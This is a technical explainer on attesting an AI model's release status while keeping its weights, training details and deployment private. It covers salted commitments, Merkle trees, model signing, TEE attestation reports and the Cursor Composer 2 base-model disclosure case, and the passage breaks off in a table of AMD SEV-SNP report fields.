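# Proving a model's release status without revealing its weights, training or deployment

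## What release evidence contains and what a hash can hide

An AI company usually runs its models on its own servers and sells access over the network. Customers send text and get text back, but the exchange doesn't show which file of weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) produced the reply. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) notes that a user may be getting a cheaper model than the one they paid for, and that the difference can be hard to notice. The same worry arises outside AI. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) treats it as fairly ordinary for an organisation to claim to run one program while outsiders suspect it of running another.

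Suppose a hospital may use only the version of a model that passed certain safety tests. It wants evidence that the served model is that version and that nobody has withdrawn it since. The developer is willing to give that evidence, but not to reveal the weights, the training recipe or a list of its other customers. Balan and colleagues see the same conflict in European regulation, where the AI Act calls for audits and technical documentation while companies want to keep models and data private.

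A natural name for such evidence is "model-state attestation", but the term is not settled, so its parts need defining. The *model state* is a model's weights, adapters, configuration and serving software at a given moment. (An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained on top of a larger model to specialise it.) An *attestation* is a signed statement about a system's state that someone else can check. The *release status* is the further claim that a given model state passed its tests, has approval for a stated use and remains in force. Attesting to a model state does not establish its release status, because a server can give flawless evidence that it runs version 2.1 an hour after the developer withdrew that version.

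### An invented release record

Take a made-up model, Tern-2, whose developer keeps one record for each deployment.

| Field | Value | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Weights hash | SHA-256 digest beginning 9f3c | Weights |
| Parameter count | 72 billion | Weights |
| Test score | 91.4% on the required safety test (pass mark 90%) | Weights |
| Base model | Alder-72B, another company's open-weight model | Training configuration |
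| Training settings | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵, sequence length 2,048, dropout 0.05 and three more | Training configuration |
| Training compute | 4.3 × 10²³ operations | Training configuration |
| Serving image | Inference server 4.2.1, with its digest | Deployment |
| Region | Frankfurt | Deployment |
| Customer adapter | Summaries of patient notes, for one hospital group | Deployment |
| Status | Approved for clinical summaries; not withdrawn | Deployment |

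The classes are based on which secret an item could reveal. The customer adapter consists of weights, but it is listed under deployment because its presence in a record reveals who the customer is and how they use the model. The hospital needs only the last row, and the other nine are included so that someone can check it.

Combining fields can also reveal unlisted information, such as the size of the training set. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Dividing 4.3 × 10²³ operations by six times 72 billion parameters gives a training set of roughly a trillion tokens.

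Software suppliers have already faced a version of this problem. SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains, defines a *verification summary*, which is a signed statement that a verifier checked a piece of software against a policy. The format is partly meant to let a producer keep its build pipeline confidential, and SLSA's examples of details to hide are a supplier's name and a security patch still under embargo. However, readers who see only the summary have to trust whoever wrote it.

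### Who reads the evidence

The verifier, the party that checks the claim, is the hardest reader to guard against because it has to receive some evidence. Work in this area usually assumes an "honest but curious" verifier, which follows the protocol but tries to learn whatever it can from what it receives. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) makes this assumption, as does *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) for its auditor.

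A competitor has less access and a narrower interest. It can learn how the model was trained from the base model, settings and compute, and can identify a potential customer from the region and adapter.

An attacker would look first at the serving image in the release record. If the record lists inference server 4.2.1, and that version has a known flaw fixed in 4.2.2, the attacker learns which flaw to exploit. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues note in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference document for this kind of evidence, that knowing a device runs a weak firmware version helps an attacker target it. Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann (2026) argue in *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* that the older architecture considered only in passing that the verifier itself might be malicious and might use attestation to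 extract secrets. Their paper is a working draft with no formal standing yet, but the objection seems right, and it applies with some force to a developer whose verifier is also a large customer with terms to negotiate.

### The cryptographic parts

A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly make one for a new message. If the developer signs Tern-2's record, the hospital can tell who vouched for it and that nobody has altered it since. Signing the record does not hide its contents or guarantee that they are true.

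A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called the digest or hash. SHA-256 returns 256 bits whether the input is one word or 144 gigabytes of weights. The same input always gives the same digest, changing one bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same digest or to run the function backwards. A *measurement* is a hash of code or data that a machine records as evidence of what it loaded. The *reference value* is the hash that a verifier expects.

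A commitment is the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. Luck and colleagues write it as com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the message and ρ is a fresh random value. *Binding* means that the sender cannot later open the same commitment to a different message, and *hiding* means that the commitment reveals nothing about m. In their account of model certification, the provider commits to its private model at the audit, and the customer later checks each answer against that commitment, which stops the provider from passing the audit with one model and serving another.

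In a commitment built from a hash function, ρ is called a *salt*, a random value that the developer hashes together with a field. To open the field, the developer discloses the field and its salt, and the verifier recomputes the hash. Each field needs its own salt, because if all ten rows of the Tern-2 record shared one, opening the region field would also reveal the salt that protects the training settings.

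A Merkle tree lets one short value fix many items. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, give an example with four parties, A to D. Each party's data hash to a leaf, L, and the top of the tree, the root, is

root = Hash(Hash(L_A, L_B), Hash(L_C, L_D)).

Anyone can check that C's item belongs by recomputing the root from L_C, L_D and Hash(L_A, L_B). The number of extra hashes grows with the logarithm of the number of items, so ten fields need at most four. But C does receive L_D. If D's item is something like a region, C can work it out by hashing the names of a few dozen data-centre locations and comparing the results with L_D, unless the leaves are salted.

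A transparency log is a public append-only record in which nobody can alter or remove an entry unnoticed. The operator typically arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and signs the root, so that outsiders can check that an entry is present and that old entries have not changed. Imamura describes one such service, by Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, that records signed claims about source releases, builds and reviews and returns receipts for them. A log makes it risky for the developer to show the regulator one record and the hospital another. It can also record that an approval has been withdrawn, which matters because the signature on the original approval stays valid forever. But anything the developer puts in the log without hiding it becomes public. Allen and colleagues similarly note that blockchains protect the correctness of a computation but do not by themselves keep it confidential.

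A *zero-knowledge* proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For Tern-2 the statement might be "the weights under this commitment score at least 90% on this test", and the private evidence, or witness, would be the weights. The proof must also be *complete* (an honest prover with a true statement succeeds) and *sound* (no prover can get a false statement accepted). Soundness alone can be too weak. Balan and colleagues give the example of SHA-256 restricted to 257-bit inputs. There are more such inputs than digests, so two must collide, and anyone can prove that a collision exists without having found one. Similarly, a proof that some suitable model exists is of little use to a hospital. Luck and colleagues therefore ask for *knowledge soundness*, which means that if the verifier accepts, the prover holds a valid witness.

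A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that isolates a computation from the machine's own operator and signs reports of what it runs. Duddu and He write the report as

σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce),

where the signing key sits inside the hardware and the nonce is a fresh random number from the verifier, so that the operator cannot replay last week's report. TEEs are far cheaper to use than zero-knowledge proofs of the same computation. In exchange, the verifier has to trust the chip maker and the chip, including its resistance to side channels (leaks through timing, memory access and the like), which Duddu and He leave out of their scope.

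### Attester, verifier and relying party

Birkholz and colleagues give names to the parties in such an exchange. The *attester* is the system whose state is in question, and it produces *evidence*. The *verifier* compares the evidence with reference values, applies a policy and issues an *attestation result*. The *relying party* acts on that result. An *endorser*, usually the hardware maker, vouches for the attester's ability to sign honest evidence, and a *reference value provider* supplies the expected hashes. In the Tern-2 case, the server in Frankfurt is the attester and the hospital is the relying party. The verifier might be an auditing firm or the hospital's own software. The developer makes the claim, so it is the prover in the cryptographic sense.

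The developer normally also supplies the reference values, which is a weakness when the program is proprietary. The verifier can hash a public program independently, but for a proprietary one it has only the developer's word for what the expected hash stands for. It can then confirm only that, in Imamura's phrase, "something with this digest is running". Neither party can therefore simply be trusted. Imamura assumes that the developer may present forged, outdated or mismatched hashes and certificates, and that the verifier would like to learn the developer's secrets.

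Who sees the raw evidence depends on its route. In the *passport model*, the attester sends evidence to the verifier and shows the relying party only the result. In the *background-check model*, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it, so the hospital could read and keep everything unless the attester encrypts the evidence for the verifier. Ounsworth and colleagues recommend that encryption, and also recommend that the verifier return a coarse result, such as "baseline satisfied", instead of a list of components. A coarse result can still leak a little because, as Birkholz and colleagues observe, an attacker who knows which values the relying party accepts can infer the value from the acceptance. If only two server images are currently approved, an attacker who sees "approved" knows the server is running one of those two.

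### Guessing what is under a hash

Suppose Tern-2's developer wants to commit to its training settings without disclosing them, and publishes their plain SHA-256 hash. A reader can test guesses against this hash without reversing it. She writes a plausible set of settings in the record's format, hashes it, compares the result with the published value, and tries another set if they don't match. She can find out the format because verifiers need it too.

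How many tries would she need? Engineers tend to pick round numbers. Duddu and He, who publish their own settings openly, trained their adapters with a rank (a measure of adapter size) of 64, a dropout of 0.05, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a sequence length of 2,048. If a learning rate is 1, 2, 3 or 5 times a power of ten, over five powers of ten, that makes 20 candidates. Allow 20 plausible values for each of six settings and the total is

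20⁶ = 64,000,000 records.

A machine that tests a billion hashes a second, a modest rate for a graphics card, can test all of them in 0.064 seconds.

Putting more fields under the same hash adds only limited protection. Including the test score, to one decimal place, multiplies the search time by about a thousand, to 64 seconds. Also including the region, with thirty possibilities, raises it to 32 minutes. The weights hash adds no work if the reader already has it from elsewhere in the evidence. A slower hash function doesn't help much either, since one that took a million times as long would extend the original search to only about 18 hours.

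A secret salt of 128 random bits does work, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts and the same machine would need some 10²² years to try them all against a single candidate record. The salt has to stay secret, because anyone who could read it could guess Tern-2's settings as easily as before. Password databases commonly store salts next to the hashes, but those salts are there to stop an attacker from reusing one table of guesses across many accounts.

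Duddu and He (2026) write that hashes of private values "reveal nothing about their plaintext". In their design, a language model inside a TEE works on private inputs from several parties, and the hardware signs the SHA-256 hash of each input. The hash as defined contains no salt, so the claim holds for a long, unpredictable document but not for a short or formulaic one, which can be found by hashing guesses. The verifier chooses a nonce, but it goes into the signature rather than the hash, so it doesn't prevent this. In one of their examples, a party's private set contains two drugs, warfarin and aspirin. A list of 2,000 drug names gives about two million pairs, which can all be hashed in two milliseconds. The paper mentions salted leaves when it discusses Merkle trees, so adding a salt here would be a small change, and the implementation may already include one.

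Imamura also publishes plain digests of private material but adds the missing condition that the data must carry "enough entropy to resist brute-force preimage guessing". Entropy here is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify a value. The six training settings carry about 26 bits if all 64 million combinations are equally likely, compared with 128 for the salt. Every hashed item has to meet the condition separately. Imamura's own scheme includes a digest of a private build configuration, which for some programs might consist of only a few compiler options.

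Nobody is going to guess Tern-2's weights from their hash, because at 16 bits per parameter they fill a 144-gigabyte file. The danger is that anyone who already holds a copy can hash it and look for a match. If the developer had served Alder-72B unchanged under the name Tern-2, a single comparison with the public download would show it. A thief with a leaked file could confirm that it is the production model. Two customers who receive the same weights hash can tell that they are using the same model. This is called *linkability*, the ability to tell that two pieces of evidence concern the same model, machine or customer. Ounsworth and colleagues warn that hashes of firmware and software easily become fingerprints that make such links possible.

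Recognizing a model from its hash requires an exact copy of the weights, so any further training of them prevents this. Whether a model can be recognized therefore depends on exactly what the machine hashes. Duddu and He compute one hash over the base model and the adapter together, which matches no public model's hash. If a server hashed the two files separately, anyone who had downloaded the base model could identify it.

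Adding a fresh salt to the weights hash would stop outsiders from recognizing the weights, but it would also prevent the verifier from doing the ordinary check of comparing a measurement with a reference value. The developer can share the salt with only the verifier, but the verifier can then compare the hash with every public model it can find.

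## Model names and signed file lists: Cursor's Composer 2 and OpenSSF Model Signing

The simplest evidence of which model a server runs is the name that appears in the traffic. On 19 March 2026 Cursor, an AI code editor made by the company Anysphere, launched a coding model called Composer 2. A developer who posts as Fynn sent the editor's traffic through a debugging proxy, a program that displays the data passing between an application and the network. Within hours Fynn found a request for `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn wrote that Cursor should at least rename the model ID. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, and Cursor's launch announcement had not mentioned it.

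### Decoding the identifier

| Part | Probable meaning | Support |
|---|---|---|
| accounts/anysphere | Cursor's account with a hosting company | Moonshot named the host as Fireworks AI |
| kimi-k2p5 | Built on Kimi K2.5 | Cursor confirmed it |
| rl | Trained further by reinforcement learning | Cursor confirmed it |
| 0317 | 17 March | Inferred by observers |
| s515 | An experiment number or a training step | Inferred |
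| fast | A variant served at higher speed | Inferred, and consistent with Cursor's price list |

eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed the base model and said it accounted for about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which would differ because Cursor also spent compute on reinforcement learning. Outsiders cannot check either version. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) later explained that the company took Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, continued its pretraining on a mix of mostly code, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

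The other readings are guesses, though reasonable ones. The blog WhyOps took 0317 as a training date and s515 as an internal experiment number. If the date marks the finished model, Cursor released it two days later. s515 seems at least as likely to be a training step, since Cursor describes saving the weights at every step. Cursor also mentions that one faulty arithmetic setting made training diverge after roughly a hundred steps, so a run of 515 steps would not be unusual. "Fast" may refer to a faster variant of Composer 2, which The Decoder lists at three times the standard price and which Cursor made the default.

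The identifier gave the right base model, but it also misled people about the product because it left out the continued pretraining. Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL". Cursor reports a much higher score for Composer 2 than for Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench, the company's own test, at 61.3% against 36.0%.

Cursor's official correction also helps competitors estimate how much its training compute grew. Cursor now says openly that the successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi checkpoint and that 85% of its compute went into additional training, compared with 75% for Composer 2. If both percentages count the base in the same way, Cursor's own training compute nearly doubled between the two models, from 3 times that of the base (75/25) to about 5.7 times (85/15).

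### The case for disclosing the base model

Moonshot also had an interest in Cursor naming the model. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for the earlier Kimi K2, requires any product built on the model to display "Kimi K2" prominently in its user interface if the product has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than 20 million US dollars in monthly revenue. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user quoted the same clause with "Kimi K2.5" in it and asked why Cursor had left the name out. The Decoder put Cursor at over a million daily users, far below the license's user threshold, so any duty to display the name probably depended on revenue.

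It is unclear whether Cursor broke the licence. Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which may have had its own terms. But VentureBeat thought that Cursor might not have met the attribution requirement at first, and pointed out that government and business customers increasingly care where a model comes from. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

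Whether a company needs a contract can also depend on its base model. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that Moonshot's stricter licence for a later model requires a business that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its revenue exceeds 20 million dollars over twelve consecutive months. A developer that hides its base model from everyone hides it from the only party entitled to enforce the licence. The developer of Tern-2, the invented model of the previous section, could sensibly disclose the base to Alder-72B's owner and to an auditor, even if it keeps the base secret from competitors.

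### Opaque and per-customer identifiers

Fynn's suggestion is easy to follow. The editor can ask for "composer-2", and a gateway on the company's side can translate that into the internal name. With its previous model, Composer 1.5, Cursor had instead blocked users from intercepting requests, and it quickly restored that protection after Fynn's post. Blocking is the weaker defence because users control their own machines and may get around it. With a gateway, the internal name never leaves the company, so users can't see it through a proxy.

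An *opaque identifier* is a string with no readable content, such as m-7c41e09b, which the developer links to a model state in a private table. Outsiders can't decode the string to learn about the model. But if every customer sees the same string, observers can tell that those customers are using the same model, as they could with a shared weights hash. Anyone who monitors the string can also tell when the developer switches versions.

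A *per-customer identifier* stops customers from making that link. The developer can draw a random one for each customer or compute it with a keyed hash, which nobody without the key can reproduce:

identifier = HMAC(key, model state ‖ customer),

where HMAC is a standard keyed hash and ‖ means joining two values. An ordinary hash of the same two values would not do, since outsiders could guess them. With a keyed one, the hospital and a bank both run Tern-2 and see unrelated strings.

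This makes it harder for honest customers to check which model they have. The hospital can no longer compare its identifier with the bank's, or with one in a published test report, to see whether they refer to the same model. The developer could therefore give one customer a cheaper version without creating an obvious mismatch. Someone with the key has to confirm which model state an identifier represents. If that is an auditor, the auditor can work out which customers run which models.

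Both kinds of identifier still change when the model does. A developer could hide its release dates by replacing all identifiers every week, whether or not anything had changed, but then customers could no longer use them to tell when the model had changed, which they may well want to know. Renaming a model also doesn't hide how it behaves. The Decoder credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined Composer 2 themselves, which they could still have done if the model had a better name.

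These identifiers are all flawed as evidence of release status because the developer writes them and can replace the weights behind one without changing it.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

A signed file list ties a name to particular files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for such lists, developed by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The format covers weights, configuration files, tokenizers (which split text into tokens) and datasets as one unit. Signing takes three steps and an optional fourth.

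1. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists SHA-256 and another hash function, BLAKE2, as choices, and the tool can hash a large file whole or in pieces.
2. It writes the path and digest of each file into a manifest. Red Hat describes the manifest as a Statement in the format of in-toto, a project for signed claims about software. In in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, each item that a Statement covers has a name and a digest.
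3. It signs the manifest. According to the page for the software package *model-signing 1.1.1*, the tool puts the manifest and signature in an envelope, and stores the envelope together with the material needed to check it. All of this goes into a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. If the signer uses the public service of Sigstore, an open-source signing project, the service also records the signature in a public transparency log.

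Signers can use an ordinary key, a company certificate or *keyless* signing. In keyless signing, the signer logs in with an existing account and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that names the account, so nobody has to protect a key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows the commands for checking such a signature. The verifier supplies the folder, the signature, the expected identity and the service that confirmed that identity. The tool then hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed hashes.

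Version 1.0 of the tool came out before the format's announcement in June 2025, and a copy of the package page from May 2026 shows version 1.1.1. Maruseac and colleagues thank contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and several other companies. That indicates broad backing for the format, but the announcement lists no developer that routinely signs releases with it.

A valid signature on the file list doesn't establish Tern-2's release status, because it doesn't cover the safety test or a later withdrawal. The announcement describes plans to add fields for the model version, training data sources, hardware and compliance. Those fields could bring the format closer to a statement of release status, but they would also put more of the training configuration in the record.

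### Reading a manifest

Public models give an idea of what a competitor could learn from a manifest. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, displays the name, SHA-256 digest and size of each large file. Its copy of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 splits the weights into 64 pieces, called shards, named model-00001-of-000064.safetensors and so on. Moonshot publishes these files anyway, but for a developer with closed weights, almost every column of such a list would reveal something new.

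The ending *.safetensors* identifies the file format, and the number 64 suggests the model's size, since anyone who knows a developer's usual shard size can multiply it by the number of shards to estimate the total. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.7 Code*, a copy of a later model, is 595 gigabytes in the same number of shards, or about 9.3 gigabytes each. Both copies also contain files with more direct names, configuration_deepseek.py and kimi_k25_processor.py, so a company that built privately on one of these models and kept the file names would repeat Cursor's mistake in a signed document.

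The manifest holds no file sizes, and developers would be wise not to add them, because exact sizes can reveal a good part of a model's architecture without anyone opening a file. In the K2.6 copy, shards 2 to 10 are each 9,809,047,464 bytes long, while shard 11 and those listed after it are exactly 3,472 bytes longer. This is probably because each of these shards holds one layer of the network, counted from zero. Shard 11 would then hold layer 10, the first with a two-digit number, which makes the name of every array in the shard one character longer. That puts the number of arrays per layer near 3,472. Moonshot gives the number of experts (parallel sub-networks in a layer) as 384, and nine arrays for each would account for 3,456 of them.

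Even one shard digest that matches one of Alder-72B's reveals the base model. This happens when a developer trains only an adapter and leaves the base files unchanged. It can also happen when the developer freezes one component, such as the part that processes images, and that component has its own shard. Repacking the weights into different shards or converting them to another number format removes the match, even if the model is the same.

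Composer 2 would probably have passed this test. Cursor updated all the parameters in reinforcement learning, after continued pretraining, so its weight shards would almost certainly have matched nothing in Kimi K2.5. But training the weights doesn't change the tokenizer file. That file's digest, beginning b6c497a7, is the same on three Hugging Face pages for copies of different Moonshot models: *kimi-k2.5 / tiktoken.model*, *kimi-k2 / tiktoken.model* and *Moonlight-16B-A3B.w4a16 / tiktoken.model*. If Cursor had kept the file and published a manifest, a reader could have identified the model family by looking up one digest, but not the specific model Cursor had used.

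Those pages also let readers compare versions. Moonshot evidently kept its tokenizer from Kimi K2 to K2.5. If 60 of Tern-2's 64 shards likewise had the same digests in the next release, a competitor would know that the developer had retrained at most four shards' worth of the network, and could guess which layers from the shard numbers.

If a small file's hash is unsalted, someone can work out the file's contents by guessing. The listing for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.5* includes a 52-byte file that, judging by its place in the list, holds the default settings for generating text. Suppose Tern-2 has a similar file with two unknown numbers, a maximum text length and the code of the token that ends a reply. With 100 plausible lengths and a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, there are 16 million candidates. A machine testing a billion hashes a second could try them all in 0.016 seconds. Those two numbers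 are hardly secrets, but a file that names the customer whose adapter to load would be just as easy to guess.

A keyless signature includes the signer's account, and the public log records when the signature was added. If employees sign with their own accounts, outsiders can see who handles releases. If the developer signs every release candidate, outsiders can also count the candidates and see when they become more frequent. An entry for Composer 2 on 17 March would have signalled the release two days early, and Cursor could not have removed the entry.

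### Hiding the file list, the log and the signer

The developer can publish a single Merkle root in place of the list. Each leaf covers one file:

leaf = SHA-256(salt ‖ path ‖ file digest).

If the developer gives each file a fresh 128-bit salt, an outsider who has every public model still can't test whether any of those models' shards are in the tree. Using new salts for each release also hides which files stayed the same. To hide the number of shards, the developer can add dummy leaves to bring the tree up to a fixed size, say 128 leaves. The salts then take up 2 kilobytes, and proving that a file is in the tree takes seven hashes, or 224 bytes.

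The extra computation is negligible, but verification becomes harder to organise. The tool is designed for a list of files, so both sides need modified software, and the developer has to keep the salts and send them privately to anyone who will check the files. Those recipients can still look for matches with public models. If the auditor sees all the files anyway, a simpler option is to put a small file of random bytes in the model's folder before signing. The manifest then contains one digest that no outsider can predict, so the developer can publish a hash of the whole manifest without letting outsiders test guesses against it. But proving anything about one file then requires handing over the entire manifest.

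Neither method hides the time of signing or the signer's account. To hide them, the format allows a private Sigstore service, whose log only chosen parties can read. A private log protects less well against an operator who shows different readers different histories. A developer can recover some of the protection by publishing the log's signed root every day, even when nothing has happened, and adding dummy entries if the published data include a count. Readers can then compare roots without seeing releases, but they still depend on the operator to prove that a particular record is in the log.

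Signing with a bare key avoids both the log and the named account, but the company has to protect the key and tell everyone if someone steals it. A shared account for releases is the simplest way to protect employees' privacy, though it doesn't hide the timing.

Merrill, Newman and colleagues proposed a more thorough way to hide the signer in *Speranza* (2023), designed for public software repositories. The repository privately records who may sign each package and publishes only a commitment to that person's identity. When the person signs, the certificate authority issues a certificate for a second commitment to the same identity, made with different randomness. The signer then proves in zero knowledge that both commitments contain the same identity. A standard construction, the Pedersen commitment, shows how this can work. Let x encode the identity, and let g and h be public elements of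 a suitable mathematical group, chosen so that nobody knows how to write one as a power of the other. The commitments are

C₁ = gˣhʳ and C₂ = gˣhˢ,

with r and s random. Dividing one by the other cancels the identity and leaves hʳ⁻ˢ. The signer proves knowledge of the exponent r − s without revealing it. If the identities differed, some power of g would remain in the quotient, and the signer could not give such a proof.

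Verifiers learn that an authorised person signed, but not which one. The repository and the certificate authority still know who signed, and both would have to change their systems to support the scheme. It suits a volunteer package maintainer who doesn't want their email address in a permanent public record. It would do less for Tern-2's developer, because the package name would still identify the company and the log would still show the time.

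### What a customer without the weights can check

The hospital in the Tern-2 example buys access to the model over the network, so it has no files to hash. It can check the evidence, but not the model that the evidence describes.

| The developer provides | What the hospital can check |
|---|---|
| A descriptive name | Whether the name changes in its own traffic |
| An opaque identifier | Whether it changes, and whether other customers see the same one |
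| A per-customer identifier | Whether its own identifier changes; it needs an auditor to link it to the approved model |
| A public signed manifest | Who signed the list, which files changed since the last release, and whether any match a public model |
| A root over salted hashes | Who signed the root, and that any file entry the developer opens belongs to it |
| An entry in a private log | That the entry is under a root which other readers also see, if the operator supplies the proof |
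| A signature with a hidden signer | That somebody with authority over the package signed |

The public manifest lets the hospital check the most, but it also reveals the most to a competitor. A test report that quotes the same manifest digest would let the hospital confirm that the tester and the developer mean the same files. But the server in Frankfurt could load other files and send back text as usual. Sharif makes the same objection in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, writing that Sigstore signs model files at rest and does not cover a running model's outputs. To connect the signed list to the service, the server has to measure the files as it loads them and report the result in a way that its operator cannot forge.

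## Hardware attestation reports and what they say about a deployment

A report from a trusted execution environment (TEE) can connect a signed file list to the running service, but the report describes a particular machine as well as its software. A customer who only wants to know which model is running may also learn which cloud account the developer uses and roughly how many servers it has.

### How a machine makes a report

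In the Tern-2 example, an attestation would go roughly like this.

1. The server starts a protected virtual machine, and the hardware hashes the initial contents of its memory.
2. The hospital's verifier sends a nonce.
3. Software inside the virtual machine hands the nonce to the hardware's firmware. The firmware puts it in a report with the launch hash and some details of the machine, and signs the report.
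4. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the signing key up to the chip maker's root key. It checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the launch hash with a reference value from the developer or from a public log of permitted software.

The software can also put a hash of its encryption key in the report. The hospital then encrypts patient notes to that key, and a server that forwards someone else's report can't read them. All of this assumes that nobody has extracted the signing key by a physical attack.

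The launch hash usually doesn't cover the weights, because a 144-gigabyte file loads after start-up. Imamura describes how Linux can hash files as the machine opens them and add each one to a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

new value = Hash(old value ‖ new entry).

The report includes the register's value, but the verifier needs the log of entries to interpret it. The log contains the path and hash of every file, so it leaks the same information as a signed manifest. The developer can avoid sending a log by building the expected weights hash into the launch image, along with code that loads only weights matching that hash. The launch hash then fixes the weights indirectly.

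### AWS Nitro Enclaves

A Nitro Enclave is an isolated virtual machine split off from an ordinary Amazon cloud server, which AWS calls the parent instance. AWS's hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart, measures the enclave and signs the result, so the verifier has to trust AWS. Suppose Tern-2's developer runs the gateway for its service in an enclave. The table, based on AWS's *Verifying the root of trust*, lists the fields of the document the enclave would get. PCR stands for platform configuration register.

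| Field | Contents | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| module_id | Identifier of the issuing module | Which documents come from the same module |
| timestamp | Time of creation, in milliseconds | When the enclave asked for the document |
| digest | Name of the hash function, SHA-384 | Nothing |
| PCR0 | Hash of the enclave image | When any of the software changes |
| PCR1 | Hash of the kernel and start-up files | When they change, and the version if the reader has a copy |
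| PCR2 | Hash of the application | When the developer's own code changes |
| PCR3 | Hash of the parent's cloud role | The account number and role name, by guessing |
| PCR4 | Hash of the parent's instance ID | Which documents come from the same server |
| PCR8 | Hash of the certificate that signed the image | Which images have the same signer |
| certificate, cabundle | The signing key's certificate and the chain above it | The issuing module again |
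| public_key, user_data, nonce | Optional, up to 1,024 bytes each | Whatever the two sides put there |

A customer who saves an attestation document every day can learn quite a lot from the separate hashes. If PCR1 changes and PCR2 doesn't, the developer has updated the kernel or start-up files. Several new values of PCR2 in the week after a public incident would suggest emergency fixes.

PCR8 stays the same across updates as long as the developer keeps the same signing certificate. A verifier could check PCR8 alone and avoid needing a new reference value for each release, but an old image that the developer has withdrawn would also pass. A developer could partly address this by using short-lived certificates to make approvals lapse, because an enclave won't start from an image whose signing certificate has expired. AWS's sample command creates a certificate valid for 20 days. Expiry apparently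 wouldn't stop an enclave that is already running.

Enclaves started in debug mode produce registers that are all zeros, which a verifier has to reject. The certificate that signs the document expires after three hours, according to Gonzalez in *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves*, and its name field carries information about the issuing module. AWS tells verifiers to switch off revocation-list checks, presumably because certificates this short-lived don't need them.

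### Finding the cloud role behind PCR3

A cloud role is a named set of permissions that a server can use. AWS identifies each one by a string such as `arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/Webserver`, in which the twelve digits are the customer's account number. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* gives a short command for computing PCR3 from this string, which amounts to

PCR3 = SHA-384(0⁴⁸ ‖ role string),

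where 0⁴⁸ means 48 zero bytes. The zeros are probably the register's starting value, since a SHA-384 digest is also 48 bytes long. They are the same for everyone, so they don't work as a salt.

AWS designed the PCR3 register for access control. A company can configure its key service to release a decryption key only to enclaves whose parent server has a certain role, and the person who writes that rule already knows the role. The privacy problem arises when the developer forwards the same attestation document to a customer, because the signature covers every field and the developer can't delete PCR3 without invalidating it.

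Suppose a competitor gets hold of the document and guesses that the role is called "inference". It doesn't know the account number, which leaves 10¹² possibilities. A machine that tests a billion hashes a second needs

10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 1,000 seconds,

or about 17 minutes, to try them all. If the competitor has a list of a thousand likely role names, the search takes eleven and a half days on one machine, or less than three hours on a hundred. A match confirms both the account number and the name.

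Someone who knows the account number can search far faster, and business partners often exchange account numbers to share files. Testing a million common role names then takes a thousandth of a second. Roles often have descriptive names, so a developer might well create one called "tern2-" followed by the customer's name. Five thousand hospital groups, each written in two hundred ways, make a million candidates, which can be tested just as quickly. A reader with that list could find out which group the server belongs to.

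The developer can fix this fairly easily by putting 32 random hexadecimal digits in the role name. The digits contain 128 random bits, so they work as a salt as long as the developer keeps the name out of public files and support tickets. But PCR3 is still the same in every document made under that role, so readers can link those documents until the developer creates a new role.

PCR4 follows the same formula, with the server's instance ID in place of the role string. AWS's example ID, i-1234567890abcdef0, has 17 hexadecimal digits, which allows 16¹⁷ or about 3 × 10²⁰ values. If AWS assigns IDs at random, the same machine would need more than 9,000 years to try them all. But anyone who already has the ID, such as a former employee with an old server inventory, can confirm it with a single hash. The developer should also check whether the module_id field shows the instance ID in plain text,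 as it appears to in sample documents that engineers have posted online, because hashing the ID in PCR4 would then not hide it.

### AMD SEV-SNP

SEV-SNP is AMD's technology for protecting whole virtual machines, called guests, from the cloud operator. The processor's firmware signs the report. The fields below come from AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025). The trusted computing base (TCB) is the firmware components the guest has to rely on.

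| Field | Contents | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| MEASUREMENT | Hash computed at launch | When the launch software changes |
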